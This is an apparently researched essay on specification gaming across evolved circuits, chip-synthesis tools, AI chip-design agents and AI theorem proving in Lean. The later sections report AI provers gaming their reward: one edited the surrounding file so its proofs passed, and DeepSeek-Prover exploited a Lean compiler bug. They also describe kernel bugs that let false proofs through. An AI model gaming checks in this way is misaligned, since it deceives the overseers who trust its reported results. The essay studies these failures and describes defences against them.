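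The score combined the output's average amplitude a with its frequency. In each test, the equipment took 20 samples over about 2 milliseconds, with an average frequency f, a lowest value f_min and a highest value f_max. For f above 60 Hz,

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where k is a constant. At or below 60 Hz the fitness was just a. The ratio f_min/f_max rewards steadiness, and the last bracket is largest when f equals the target. The amplitude term gave the search somewhere to start, because ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. It also rewarded any amplifier, even one whose output was noise.

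Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts, and their frequency changed rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high input resistance that a receiver needs.

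The paper does not explain how the researchers traced the signals to the computers. However, in many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near and stayed up while the person remained there, which supports the paper's account of the input.

The score measured a wave at the output and did not require the circuit to generate it. The only stray signal the experimenters had thought of was the hum of British mains electricity. The hum is at 50 Hz, so they set the 60 Hz limit to avoid mistaking it for oscillation. Switching the computers off for some of the tests might have exposed the receivers, but nobody would have had reason to do so without first suspecting the computers.

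Other circuits relied on the test equipment. In earlier experiments, Layzell found some that stopped working when the oscilloscope was unplugged. The instrument's 10-megohm input had given the circuit a path to 0 volts. Layzell confirmed this in a simulation, where the circuit worked when a resistor replaced the oscilloscope.

Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering. The disturbance from unplugging it was apparently the cause, because once the computer had reloaded them, they worked with the iron on or off. They also failed to start if the computer set the switches in a different order, perhaps because the original order left a charge somewhere in the circuit.

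Even in the successful oscillators, replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

### Scoring under several conditions

The search finds circuits that work under the conditions of the test, so one remedy is to test under more conditions. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from separate manufacturing batches, each at a different temperature and with a range of supply voltages, and basing its score on how well it did on all of them. Layzell considered two other ways to deal with temperature and rejected both. Heating and cooling one chip during each test would take far too long. Building circuits only from components that tolerate temperature changes would not help, because the FPGA's gates already tolerated them when people used the gates as intended.

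Ten chips working in parallel can score a circuit as quickly as one. A laboratory with only one test position would have to run the ten tests in turn, which would extend Thompson's two weeks of evaluations to nearly five months. Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Ten chips, five temperatures and three voltages give 150 combinations, and at five seconds each, testing 250,000 candidates would take almost six years. Any practical version therefore tests only a sample of the conditions, which is why Thompson acknowledged that success was not certain. He hoped that a circuit general enough to work in ten varied settings would also work in those between them.

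Thompson later built test equipment on this principle. It was called "the Evolvatron", according to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021). Thompson and Layzell continued the work on robustness in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

Simulators can also supply variety. Layzell cites Jakobi, who simulated only a small part of a robot's interaction with its surroundings and made that part very noisy. The resulting controllers transferred reliably to real robots. For circuits, researchers have tried "mixtrinsic" evolution, which scores candidates partly in simulation and partly on hardware. A circuit that must pass both tests cannot rely on the simulator's mistakes or on effects the simulator leaves out.

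The alternative is to accept the dependence and repeat the search wherever the circuit has to work. Thompson's 100 extra generations after the move would have taken about seven hours. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a similar idea for spacecraft, where evolution redesigns a circuit while it is in use, at temperatures below −220 °C or above 470 °C. This can make sense for a single probe, but spending seven hours tuning every copy of a mass-produced radio would be impractical.

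### Repeating the work on modern chips

The manufacturer of Thompson's FPGA discontinued it soon after the experiments. Other companies kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret, so for years researchers could not easily evolve circuits on FPGAs in this way. Outsiders removed this obstacle for one inexpensive family, the Lattice iCE40, when they worked out its format and published it in 2015.

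Whitley and colleagues used these chips to evolve an oscillator. They scored each circuit by 1/|f − n|, where f was the target frequency and n the number of times the output rose past 2 volts in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but its pulses were irregular, and its frequency was sometimes off by as much as 100 Hz when they measured it again. The score counted pulses without checking their spacing, so a circuit that emitted all its pulses in the first half of the second would have scored just as well.

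They then loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and the circuit recovered as the chip cooled. After they refrigerated the chip to 7 °C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up. A hand-designed ring of cells ran on all four chips at 9.4 to 9.9 MHz. The chips differ, but the evolved circuit was far more sensitive to the differences than the ring was. This evidence comes from only one circuit, which was unstable even on its original chip.

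*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reproduced the tone discriminator on an iCE40. The main practical obstacle had been loading each candidate, which took Whitley and colleagues about 3.5 seconds, or ten days for 250,000 candidates before any testing. The 2022 system made over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches, which would cut the loading to about two hours. Shorter configuration files can provide part of such a gain. *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan, 2022) removed redundant data from the files and estimated that this saves more than 11 hours per 250,000 loads. Faster loading also reduces the time needed to test each circuit under several conditions, though playing the tones still takes five seconds.

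### Unmodelled physics as the aim

The results of these experiments were partly intended, because Thompson wanted the search to use the silicon's physical behaviour freely. He said the finished circuit's temperature range was as much as anyone could reasonably expect. Human designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because nobody can solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) argues that these restrictions limit engineers to a small region of the possible circuits, and that evolution can find better designs outside it. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1996) accepts that this freedom creates difficulties, including the need to make circuits robust to noise and faults.

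Bird and Layzell considered the accidental radio the most interesting result of the experiment, because the circuit had acquired a new sense without anyone specifying which signals it could detect. They knew of only one earlier device like it, which Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask passed current through a metal-salt solution, where iron threads grew between electrodes, and rewarded useful behaviour with more current. After about half a day, the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could produce such a sensor, because the programmer would have to decide in advance which influences exist. EEJournal's *Designless brain like chips created through artificial evolution* describes more recent research that uses evolution to configure a network of up to 100 gold nanoparticles, even though the researchers do not know exactly how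 the particles connect.

The claim that evolved circuits are compact is plausible but not firmly established. Thompson thought the 32 cells took up much less silicon than a human design would, but conceded that a brilliant designer might prove this wrong. The paper includes no rival design built under the same restrictions. Evolved circuits may also be smaller partly because they don't have to tolerate variation between components. Layzell notes that an amplifier built around one BC109 transistor of known gain needs only two external resistors, while one that works with any BC109, so that the transistor can be replaced, needs about four times as many external components.

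Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* objects that a circuit nobody fully understands is hard or even impossible to verify. The later analysis of the tone discriminator partly answers this. The circuit's feedback loops return to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, so an error is very unlikely to build up over months of use. The researchers could show this without knowing how the circuit measured time. But their result doesn't show that the circuit would be as reliable on another chip or in a hotter room, because the unexplained part is also the part that varies with the hardware.

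Both sides could accept a design in which engineers fix most of the circuit and leave a small part to be tuned on each chip. Whitley and colleagues cite a 2006 example in which an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the clock timing of finished chips to compensate for manufacturing differences. Each chip's settings depend on that chip, which does no harm because nobody copies them to another.

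## Automated chip design

Commercial chip designers avoid surprises like Thompson's evolved circuit by working at a level where they can ignore most of the physics. They describe a circuit in code. Software translates the code into logic gates and then into shapes on silicon, and other software checks each translation. But the translation software also searches for a small, fast circuit, and the main check compares only logical values.

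### From code to layout

A chip design starts as a written description of what the chip should do. Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code in a language such as Verilog. This code determines the value of each register at every clock tick. A synthesis tool turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A place-and-route tool then arranges the gates and wires into a layout that a factory can make.

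No program can prove that the RTL matches a prose document, so engineers simulate the RTL on many inputs and prove selected properties of it. Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, cites an estimate that verification takes over 70% of the resources spent on hardware development. Once engineers trust the RTL, they use it as the reference for later steps.

An equivalence checker compares the netlist with the RTL. It typically matches up the registers in the two versions and connects each pair of corresponding signals to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if its two inputs differ. A solver then looks for any input that makes one of these gates output 1. If none exists, the versions agree on every input. *VeriInteresting* (2026) points out that simulation, like other testing, can miss rare errors. In the design flow described in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*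 (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a netlist that fails the equivalence check does not go on to layout. After layout, another tool works out which circuit the shapes in the layout form and compares it with the netlist, while separate tools check timing and power.

### Don't-cares

A don't-care is a case for which the designer accepts any output. Suppose a circuit must switch on a motor when someone presses either "forward" or "reverse". The two buttons are the ends of a single rocker switch, so the designer assumes that nobody can press both and marks that case as a don't-care.

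| Forward | Reverse | Required output | Circuit A | Circuit B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Any | 0 | 1 |

Circuit A is an XOR gate, which takes four NAND gates to build, and Circuit B is an OR gate, which takes three. Both pass the equivalence check, so a synthesis tool that minimizes area will choose B. If someone later replaces the rocker switch with two separate buttons, B will power the motor when both are pressed, but A will not.

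If a specification leaves n bits as don't-cares, a synthesis tool can fill them in 2ⁿ ways, and choosing among them can make the circuit substantially smaller. When Fern replaced every don't-care in the control unit of a cryptographic processor with 0, the unit's area grew by almost 8%. Don't-cares also cause accidental bugs. In Verilog, the symbol X lets a synthesis tool choose either value, but a simulator treats it as an unknown value, so the simulated circuit and the real one can behave differently.

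### Unused codes in a state machine

A state machine moves between a fixed set of states and stores the current one as a binary number. Suppose an electronic lock has three states: locked (00), checking a password (01) and open (10). A correct password takes it from 01 to 10, where it stays until someone presses "close". The code 11 is unused, so the designer marks it as a don't-care.

Call the two bits s₁ and s₀. If the designer instead required the lock to go from 11 back to 00, the rule for the first bit would be

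next s₁ = (not s₁ and s₀ and correct) or (s₁ and not s₀ and not close)

With 11 as a don't-care, the synthesis tool can drop two of these conditions:

next s₁ = (s₀ and correct) or (s₁ and not close)

The two rules agree in the three used states, but in state 11 the shorter rule sends the lock to "open" unless someone is pressing "close". The lock never enters 11 in normal operation, but if a stray particle or deliberate interference flips s₁ while the lock is checking a password, it will open at the next tick, whatever the password was.

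Nahiyan and colleagues built a framework called AVFSM to find weaknesses of this kind. According to Dai and Yavuz (2022), in *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, AVFSM recovers the state machine from the finished netlist, and a person then compares it with the one in the RTL. Dai and Yavuz automated the search with a tool that finds every state the circuit can reach from its starting state, then every transition into those states from unreachable ones. It searches the netlist because synthesis tools can add transitions that the RTL did not contain.

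One of Dai and Yavuz's test designs, an audio compressor, uses six of the eight codes in a 3-bit register. Its designer wrote a rule that sends the circuit to the idle state if it enters either of the other two. This is much safer than leaving the behavior for those codes unspecified, though they warn that an attacker who can force the circuit into an unused state may still be able to exploit the jump back to idle. The tool gave no false alarms on their test designs.

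### Harmful logic that breaks no rule

A synthesis tool fills don't-cares to save area, but someone with access to the design could fill them to do harm. Malicious circuitry is called a hardware Trojan. Most detection research focuses on Trojans that violate the specification under rare conditions, such as a particular input sequence. Fern studied Trojans that never violate the specification and so don't need a rare condition to trigger them.

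Optimizers could also exploit gaps that the specification doesn't explicitly mark as don't-cares. For example, a queue on a chip has output wires that carry data when another component reads from it. The specification usually doesn't define what the wires carry at other times, and before anything has entered the queue, no correct value exists. At those times the wires could carry secret data from elsewhere on the chip, and tests would miss it because they check the wires only during a read.

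Fern points out that neither testing every possible input sequence nor using a perfect equivalence checker would expose such a Trojan. If the RTL contains don't-cares, the checker can only determine whether the netlist matches one of the permitted circuits, and the harmful circuit is one of them. A correct compiler can break noninterference for the same reason. In one of Fern's demonstrations, an ordinary user on a chip running multi-user Linux could observe the administrator's memory traffic.

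Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, search for these Trojans by asking whether a signal has any visible effect at times when it should not matter. Let x be the signal, C a condition under which its value is unspecified, and f the design's output as a function of its signals. A solver looks for two values x₀ and x₁ that satisfy

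C ∧ (f with x = x₀ ⊕ f with x = x₁)

This is true if C holds and the two outputs differ. Suppose a display shows 3 if x is greater than 2, and x + 1 otherwise. It shows 1 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, so if C can hold, the solver finds a solution and flags x. If the display ignored x whenever C held, there would be no solution.

Fern and colleagues tried this on two designs, each with and without a Trojan. Sizes are in equivalent NAND gates.

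| Design | Size without and with Trojan | Signals flagged without Trojan | Signals flagged with Trojan | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adder with a bus connection | 839 and 877 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.6–0.7 seconds |
| Serial-port controller | 5,829 and 5,836 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 8.6 seconds |

The Trojan in the serial-port controller added only seven gates, so looking for unexpected growth in the circuit would hardly have helped. Both designs are tiny, however, and modern chips have billions of transistors. Commercial equivalence checkers can run a similar test on larger designs, but the form Fern and colleagues tried checks one clock tick at a time. It failed on the serial-port controller because that design stores its bus signals before using them.

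The method also needs a list of signals and the conditions under which each one is unspecified, and Fern and colleagues say that compiling such lists is "still far from complete". Fern's thesis automates part of this work by altering signals and checking whether the design's tests detect the change. An undetected change points to behaviour that is either unspecified or poorly tested, and altering signals in the serial-port controller revealed both kinds. Designers can then fix the dangerous cases and leave the harmless don't-cares for the synthesis tool.

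### Masked circuits and glitches

Equivalence checking also doesn't cover what happens between clock ticks. Wires use power when they switch, so someone who measures a chip's power consumption can learn about the secret bits it handles. Masking defends against this by splitting each secret bit *a* into a random bit *m* and the combination *a′* = *a* ⊕ *m*, each of which looks random on its own.

Computing on masked bits is harder. Suppose a circuit must compute a AND b without exposing either, where b′ = b ⊕ n and r is a new random bit. One design computes

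a′b′ ⊕ (a′n ⊕ (mb′ ⊕ (mn ⊕ r)))

starting from the innermost bracket. The four products combine to (a′ ⊕ m)(b′ ⊕ n), which equals ab, so the result is ab ⊕ r. Every partial sum includes r and therefore looks random. Each product on its own is also independent of a and b, so one can prove that no single wire's value reveals anything about the secrets.

The proof covers only the value at which each wire settles. Real gates take time to respond, so a wire can switch several times before it settles. If r starts at 0 and its new value arrives last, the output wire carries ab unmasked until r arrives. Mangard, Popp and Gammel showed in 2005, by theory and simulation, that these brief changes, known as glitches, leave masked gates open to standard power analysis. Earlier work on masked gates had assumed that a gate's output switches at most once per clock cycle.

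A synthesis tool can cause a worse leak. XOR gives the same result in any order, so a tool optimizing for speed might add r last, and one wire would then settle at ab. An equivalence checker would accept the change because the final output is the same.

Domain-oriented masking reduces leakage by placing registers so that signals settle before the circuit combines them, but it requires more area and time. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes NetlistWhisperer, which uses fine-tuned language models to predict which wires in a netlist leak and then generates a version with this masking. A prediction is weaker than a proof, but it applies to the actual gates, where the leak occurs.

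### How AI design agents earn their rewards

Liu and colleagues surveyed 115 AI agent systems for chip design. One dated from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. They list products from three vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, all of which offer such agents. A 2026 paper cited in *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent called Design Conductor built a 1.5 GHz processor that can run Linux.

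Agents that optimize circuits usually have to pass functional tests before they earn anything for efficiency. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, trained a small language model separately on each design problem with the reward

r = 0.1 × syntax + 1 × tests + 10 × (M_ref / M)

where M is the design's area × delay × power and M_ref is the same product for a reference design. The evaluation stops at the first failure. A design that matches the reference earns 11.1, and one that halves the product earns 21.1. One that compiles but fails a test earns 0.1, so the model has a strong incentive to get past the tests by any means. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ChipSeek*, use a similar chain of rewards with tests written by GPT-5. They kept a set of tests only if known code passed it, which shows that the tests accept that code but not that they reject wrong code.

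On 44 textbook designs, Zhou and colleagues' system cut the product by a geometric mean of 65.1%, against 26.1% for the best earlier agent. A few of the results are hard to believe. An 8-bit adder's product fell to 0.014 of the reference, about a 70-fold improvement, and a small state machine's fell to 0.011. An adder that simple has little left to remove. Zhou and colleagues say their timing tool reports a delay of zero for a small number of designs, but they don't say which ones. A measurement fault therefore seems more likely than a better adder. Without the three lowest ratios, the average reduction would still be about 57%.

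Zhou and colleagues also reduced area × delay by 59.4% in part of the XuanTie C910, an industrial processor. Each candidate had to match the original on about 1,050 inputs. They describe this as functional equivalence, but the unit has 49 input bits and therefore about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs. The best candidate replaced a search through 24 positions with a search through six groups of four, which is sensible and probably correct. Because the unit has no memory, an equivalence checker could have determined whether the candidate matches the original on every input.

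*EARL* (2025) includes an equivalence checker in the reward. A model gets the highest reward when the checker finds its code equivalent to a reference implementation, so it cannot gain reward by exploiting gaps between tests. This method requires a reference for every training problem.

### Evidence of exploitation

Documented cases of agents exploiting weak tests are much rarer for chip designs than for GPU code, perhaps because fewer people have looked for them. Zhou and colleagues report no cases.

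The closest evidence comes from *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026), which notes that two existing agents, MAGE and ACE-RTL, by default improve their designs using feedback from the same tests that later score them. It also identifies benchmark problems whose tests contradict the written instructions, including 3 of the 156 in VerilogEval, a standard benchmark. An agent can pass such a problem only by disobeying the instructions. The paper's own method, which first sets a formal contract, failed all of these problems in five attempts each. With feedback from the tests, it overfitted to them too, and its pass rate was similar to the other agents'.

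Benchmark scores may also reflect memorization. Knechtel and colleagues cite a study that found near-100% contamination of the VerilogEval benchmark in most commercial models, meaning the models had probably seen its problems in training.

Properties missing from the specification are a more common problem than exploits. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026) had five frontier models generate circuits from descriptions that left out security requirements, as descriptions often do in practice. The circuits did well on functional tests but were insecure. Giving the models a catalogue of known weaknesses helped, while prompting for security made the circuits less functional. *REFORGE* (2026), a system that repairs RTL code, therefore keeps separate evidence for function, preserved behaviour, security and cost instead of a single pass-or-fail result.

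### A benchmark with hidden tests

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scoring tests secret. An agent receives a simulated chip that it can run but not inspect, and has six hours to build a netlist that behaves the same way. The tests compare the two at every clock tick. The reward is 0.5F + 0.5S, where F is the share of tests passed, weighted by length, and S compares the netlist's product of power, delay and area with the original chip's. S counts only if the netlist passes every test.

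Of 432 attempts, 58 (13%) passed every test, and GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 56 of these. Another 16 attempts scored above 99% but still failed. These included all four of GPT-6-Astra's attempts at a network controller, which all failed the same kind of test, involving replies to address requests. In one of the four, the agent's own 26 experiments had found no mismatch, so it would have approved the circuit if it had written the acceptance tests itself.

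Withholding credit for efficiency until a design passes every test removes the incentive to drop rarely used functions to save area. It also leaves few designs to reward for efficiency, since only three of the 58 that passed beat the original on the combined measure. The median passing design used 1.22 times the original's area and 1.52 times its power.

Gou and colleagues caution that their tests are finite, so passing them all does not prove equivalence. The tests also compare data wires only when the original chip signals that the data are valid. This is reasonable because a good replacement may differ at other times, but it means the tests do not check the kind of unspecified behaviour that Fern studied.

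### Strange designs that work

A machine-made design can be sound even if it looks odd or nobody can explain it. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to evolve code, had removed unnecessary bits from an already highly optimized arithmetic circuit. The changed circuit passed checks that it still worked correctly, and Google included the change in the design of an upcoming AI chip. In this case engineers could also read the new code.

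Engineers usually build radio-frequency circuits from a small set of familiar shapes whose behaviour they can calculate. Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and elsewhere instead trained a neural network to predict how almost any pattern of metal would affect a signal, and searched for patterns that gave the response they wanted. The resulting designs look like random blotches, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. The researchers had chips made, and measurements confirmed that they worked.

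Unlike Thompson's search, the radio-frequency search could use only effects that its model of electromagnetism included, and those effects are the same on every chip with the same metal pattern. Measuring the finished chips tested whether the model had left out anything important.

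## Proof search, wrong statements and faulty proof checkers

Unlike a finished chip, a computer-checked proof needs no measurement, because the checker examines the proof itself. Any valid proof also establishes the theorem, however long or ugly, so it matters less which one a search finds. But a search can still prove a different statement from the one people meant, or get the checker to accept a proof of something false.

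### How Lean checks a proof

AI systems that write formal proofs mostly use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its main mathematical library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

A Lean user states a theorem and writes instructions, called tactics, for building a proof. Lean expands the notation and runs the tactics to produce a proof term, a single expression that spells out every logical step. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the term. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of odd numbers. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, so a proof that 3 is odd consists of a number k and a proof that 3 = 2k + 1. Lean accepts the proof if k is 1 but rejects it if k is 2,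 because 2k + 1 is then 5.

With this design, nobody has to trust the tactics or the AI model that wrote them, because the kernel should reject any invalid proof term the tactics produce.

Lean also lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains how to detect this. Lean treats the gap as an axiom, and a command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. A finished proof should use only Lean's three standard axioms.

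### Proving the wrong statement

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example of a misformalization. The line `∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, whereas Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone trying to prove the statement would fail and probably find out why. An AI told to prove or disprove it could refute it in one line, and Lean's kernel would correctly accept the refutation.

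A similar slip affected a real open problem. In late 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a version of problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns sets of bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, for every such set, all large enough whole numbers are sums of distinct powers of its bases.

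The original conjecture requires that the bases have no common factor and excludes the number 1, the zeroth power of every base. Erdős later restated the problem without the condition on common factors. Without that condition, the answer is no if 1 is still excluded, because when all the bases are even, for example, every sum of their powers is even. If 1 is allowed, the problem turns out to be easy, and this is the version Aristotle proved.

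The proof lists all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, starting with a 1 for each base. Let x be any number in the list, and for a base d let dᵐ be its first power that does not come before x. The earlier powers of d add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1) because dᵐ is at least x. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, so no number in the list exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. By a known result called Brown's criterion, sums of distinct entries therefore give every positive whole number. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and the numbers before 16 add up to 26. Without the 1s, the argument fails at the first entry, so the proof doesn't settle the original conjecture.

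Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often this happens. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 Erdős problems that an online database listed as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, and an AI verifier narrowed them to 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians graded these and set aside 12 as ambiguous.

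| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 graded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

About four in five of the correct answers therefore did not address the intended question. Most of these resulted from ambiguous terms, because nobody had given Aletheia the database's conventions. Others resulted from errors in the database or in Erdős's own papers. For problem 75, the database had accurately copied a non-trivial question from a 1995 paper, and Aletheia solved it correctly, but outside experts found that Erdős had misstated the question in that paper. Of the 13 answers that addressed the intended questions, 9 were already in the literature.

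The 50 misdirected answers correspond to only 7% of the 700 problems, so their share of the correct answers is a poor measure of how many problems are badly stated. A search over many problems returns those it can solve, which favors misread problems because they are often trivial, while the intended ones may be very hard. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have helped, since a proof checker takes the statement as given.

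Sometimes the Lean code is for a different theorem from the one advertised. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that each file proved its paper's main theorem, but a reader who assumed so would be wrong about one time in eight.

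### Loopholes found during training

An AI that earns a reward for each accepted proof may also exploit the software around the kernel. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports a case from the training of a theorem-proving model. Around step 80, the share of the model's proofs that passed rose sharply. The test program checked that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything else in the file. The researchers added a parser that inspects the structure of each file for ways of cheating. When they resumed training from step 80 with the new check, the cheating largely stopped.

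*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited what the paper calls a compiler vulnerability in Lean 4.9.0. Neither model had to be told to look for a loophole, because a fake proof earned the same reward as a real one.

### Looking for bugs on purpose

People found most of the known bugs in Lean's kernel another way, by deliberately looking for them. They usually try to find a proof of falsehood, meaning a contradiction, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, and none in Lean's official kernel. That was encouraging for Lean, but the model's ability limits what such a search can find. By September, people using other models had found several bugs in Lean's kernel.

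The best-known of these involved the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean that contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

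De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces this to two unrelated bugs. For one complicated kind of data type, Lean's kernel failed to check some of the type's arguments. Nanoda checked them, but it failed to verify a type name in a different kind of expression. The false proof used both bugs, so both checkers accepted it. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of falsehood and reported the kernel bug, and the Lean developers had a fix an hour later.

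Nanoda's own fix had come out the week before, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean's ordinary front end would also have caught the malformed type, but the disproof sent the definition straight to the kernel.

Two checkers written separately are unlikely to accept the same false proof by accident, but they protect much less against someone who can run both and search for a proof that both accept. Sharing code weakens the protection further. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had ported that part from it.

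Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside Lean's kernel that the company found while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean can shorten some proofs by running compiled code and trusting the result. For one string operation with an enormous argument, the compiled code gave a different result from Lean's logical definition. This contradiction allowed a "proof" of Fermat's theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor showed the usual check marks. But trusting compiled code adds an axiom, so listing the proof's axioms would have shown that it relied on compiled code.

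In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. The DeepSeek case looks like an exception, though it did not involve the kernel. The evidence so far is that models readily find loopholes around Lean during training and can find bugs in the kernel when people ask them to. No public case shows a model getting a false proof past the kernel purely to earn a reward.

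### Comparator and independent kernels

Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. A person first writes a challenge file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the AI returns a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its code away from the rest of the machine, and exports the proof as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it makes three checks:

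1. The theorem and every definition it depends on match the challenge exactly.
2. The proof uses only permitted axioms.
3. Every kernel the user has selected accepts the proof.

The first check should block solutions that keep the theorem's wording but redefine its terms.

A challenge that requires more than a proof can still leave choices open to the solver. De Moura's example requires a number called `large` and a proof that it is greater than 37. The sample solution uses 38, but Comparator would also accept a number with a hundred digits. Comparator also cannot check whether the challenge matches its author's intent, and it will not catch a bug that affects all the selected kernels.

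The Collatz bug could do this when Comparator used only the official kernel, as Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned. An earlier bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, could not do this because Comparator runs the attacker's code and the kernel in separate processes. That bug worked only if the two shared a process, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists both among five confirmed soundness bugs, which can let a false proof through. Two of the five affected people who used Comparator without an external checker.

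In September, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. The checkers differed in which bugs they caught:

| Fault | Let a false proof through | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked arguments of a data type (Collatz) | Official kernel, lean4lean, outdated nanoda | Current nanoda |
| Answers that depended on earlier queries | Official kernel | nanoda |
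| A skipped check on access to a proof's contents | Official kernel, nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
| A memory-management counter that could overflow | Official kernel | Checkers not built on Lean's runtime |

Someone using only the official kernel and nanoda would have missed the third bug. Someone using several current checkers would probably have seen at least one of them reject each false proof. A public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena now has 36 checkers.

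### Verified kernels

Using more checkers makes a shared bug less likely but can't rule one out. Another approach is to prove that a checker never accepts an invalid proof. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official one and proved parts of it correct. The new checker took 20% to 50% longer to run than the official one. Verifying all of it requires a full mathematical account of Lean's logic and has taken years.

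Breitner looked for a shorter route in the summer of 2026. The first attempt, written with Claude, translated every Lean expression into a set and justified each step in set theory. For example, whenever the checker simplified an expression, it also had to prove that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. The checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

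Breitner's later checker, con-leche, avoids doing this work for every proof because it comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. A second verified checker, con-ron, is written in Rust. Both guarantees are relative to set theory, so they also address the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent. They still depend on the machine running the checker correctly, and they don't show that the theorem is the intended one.

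### A bet on 48 hours

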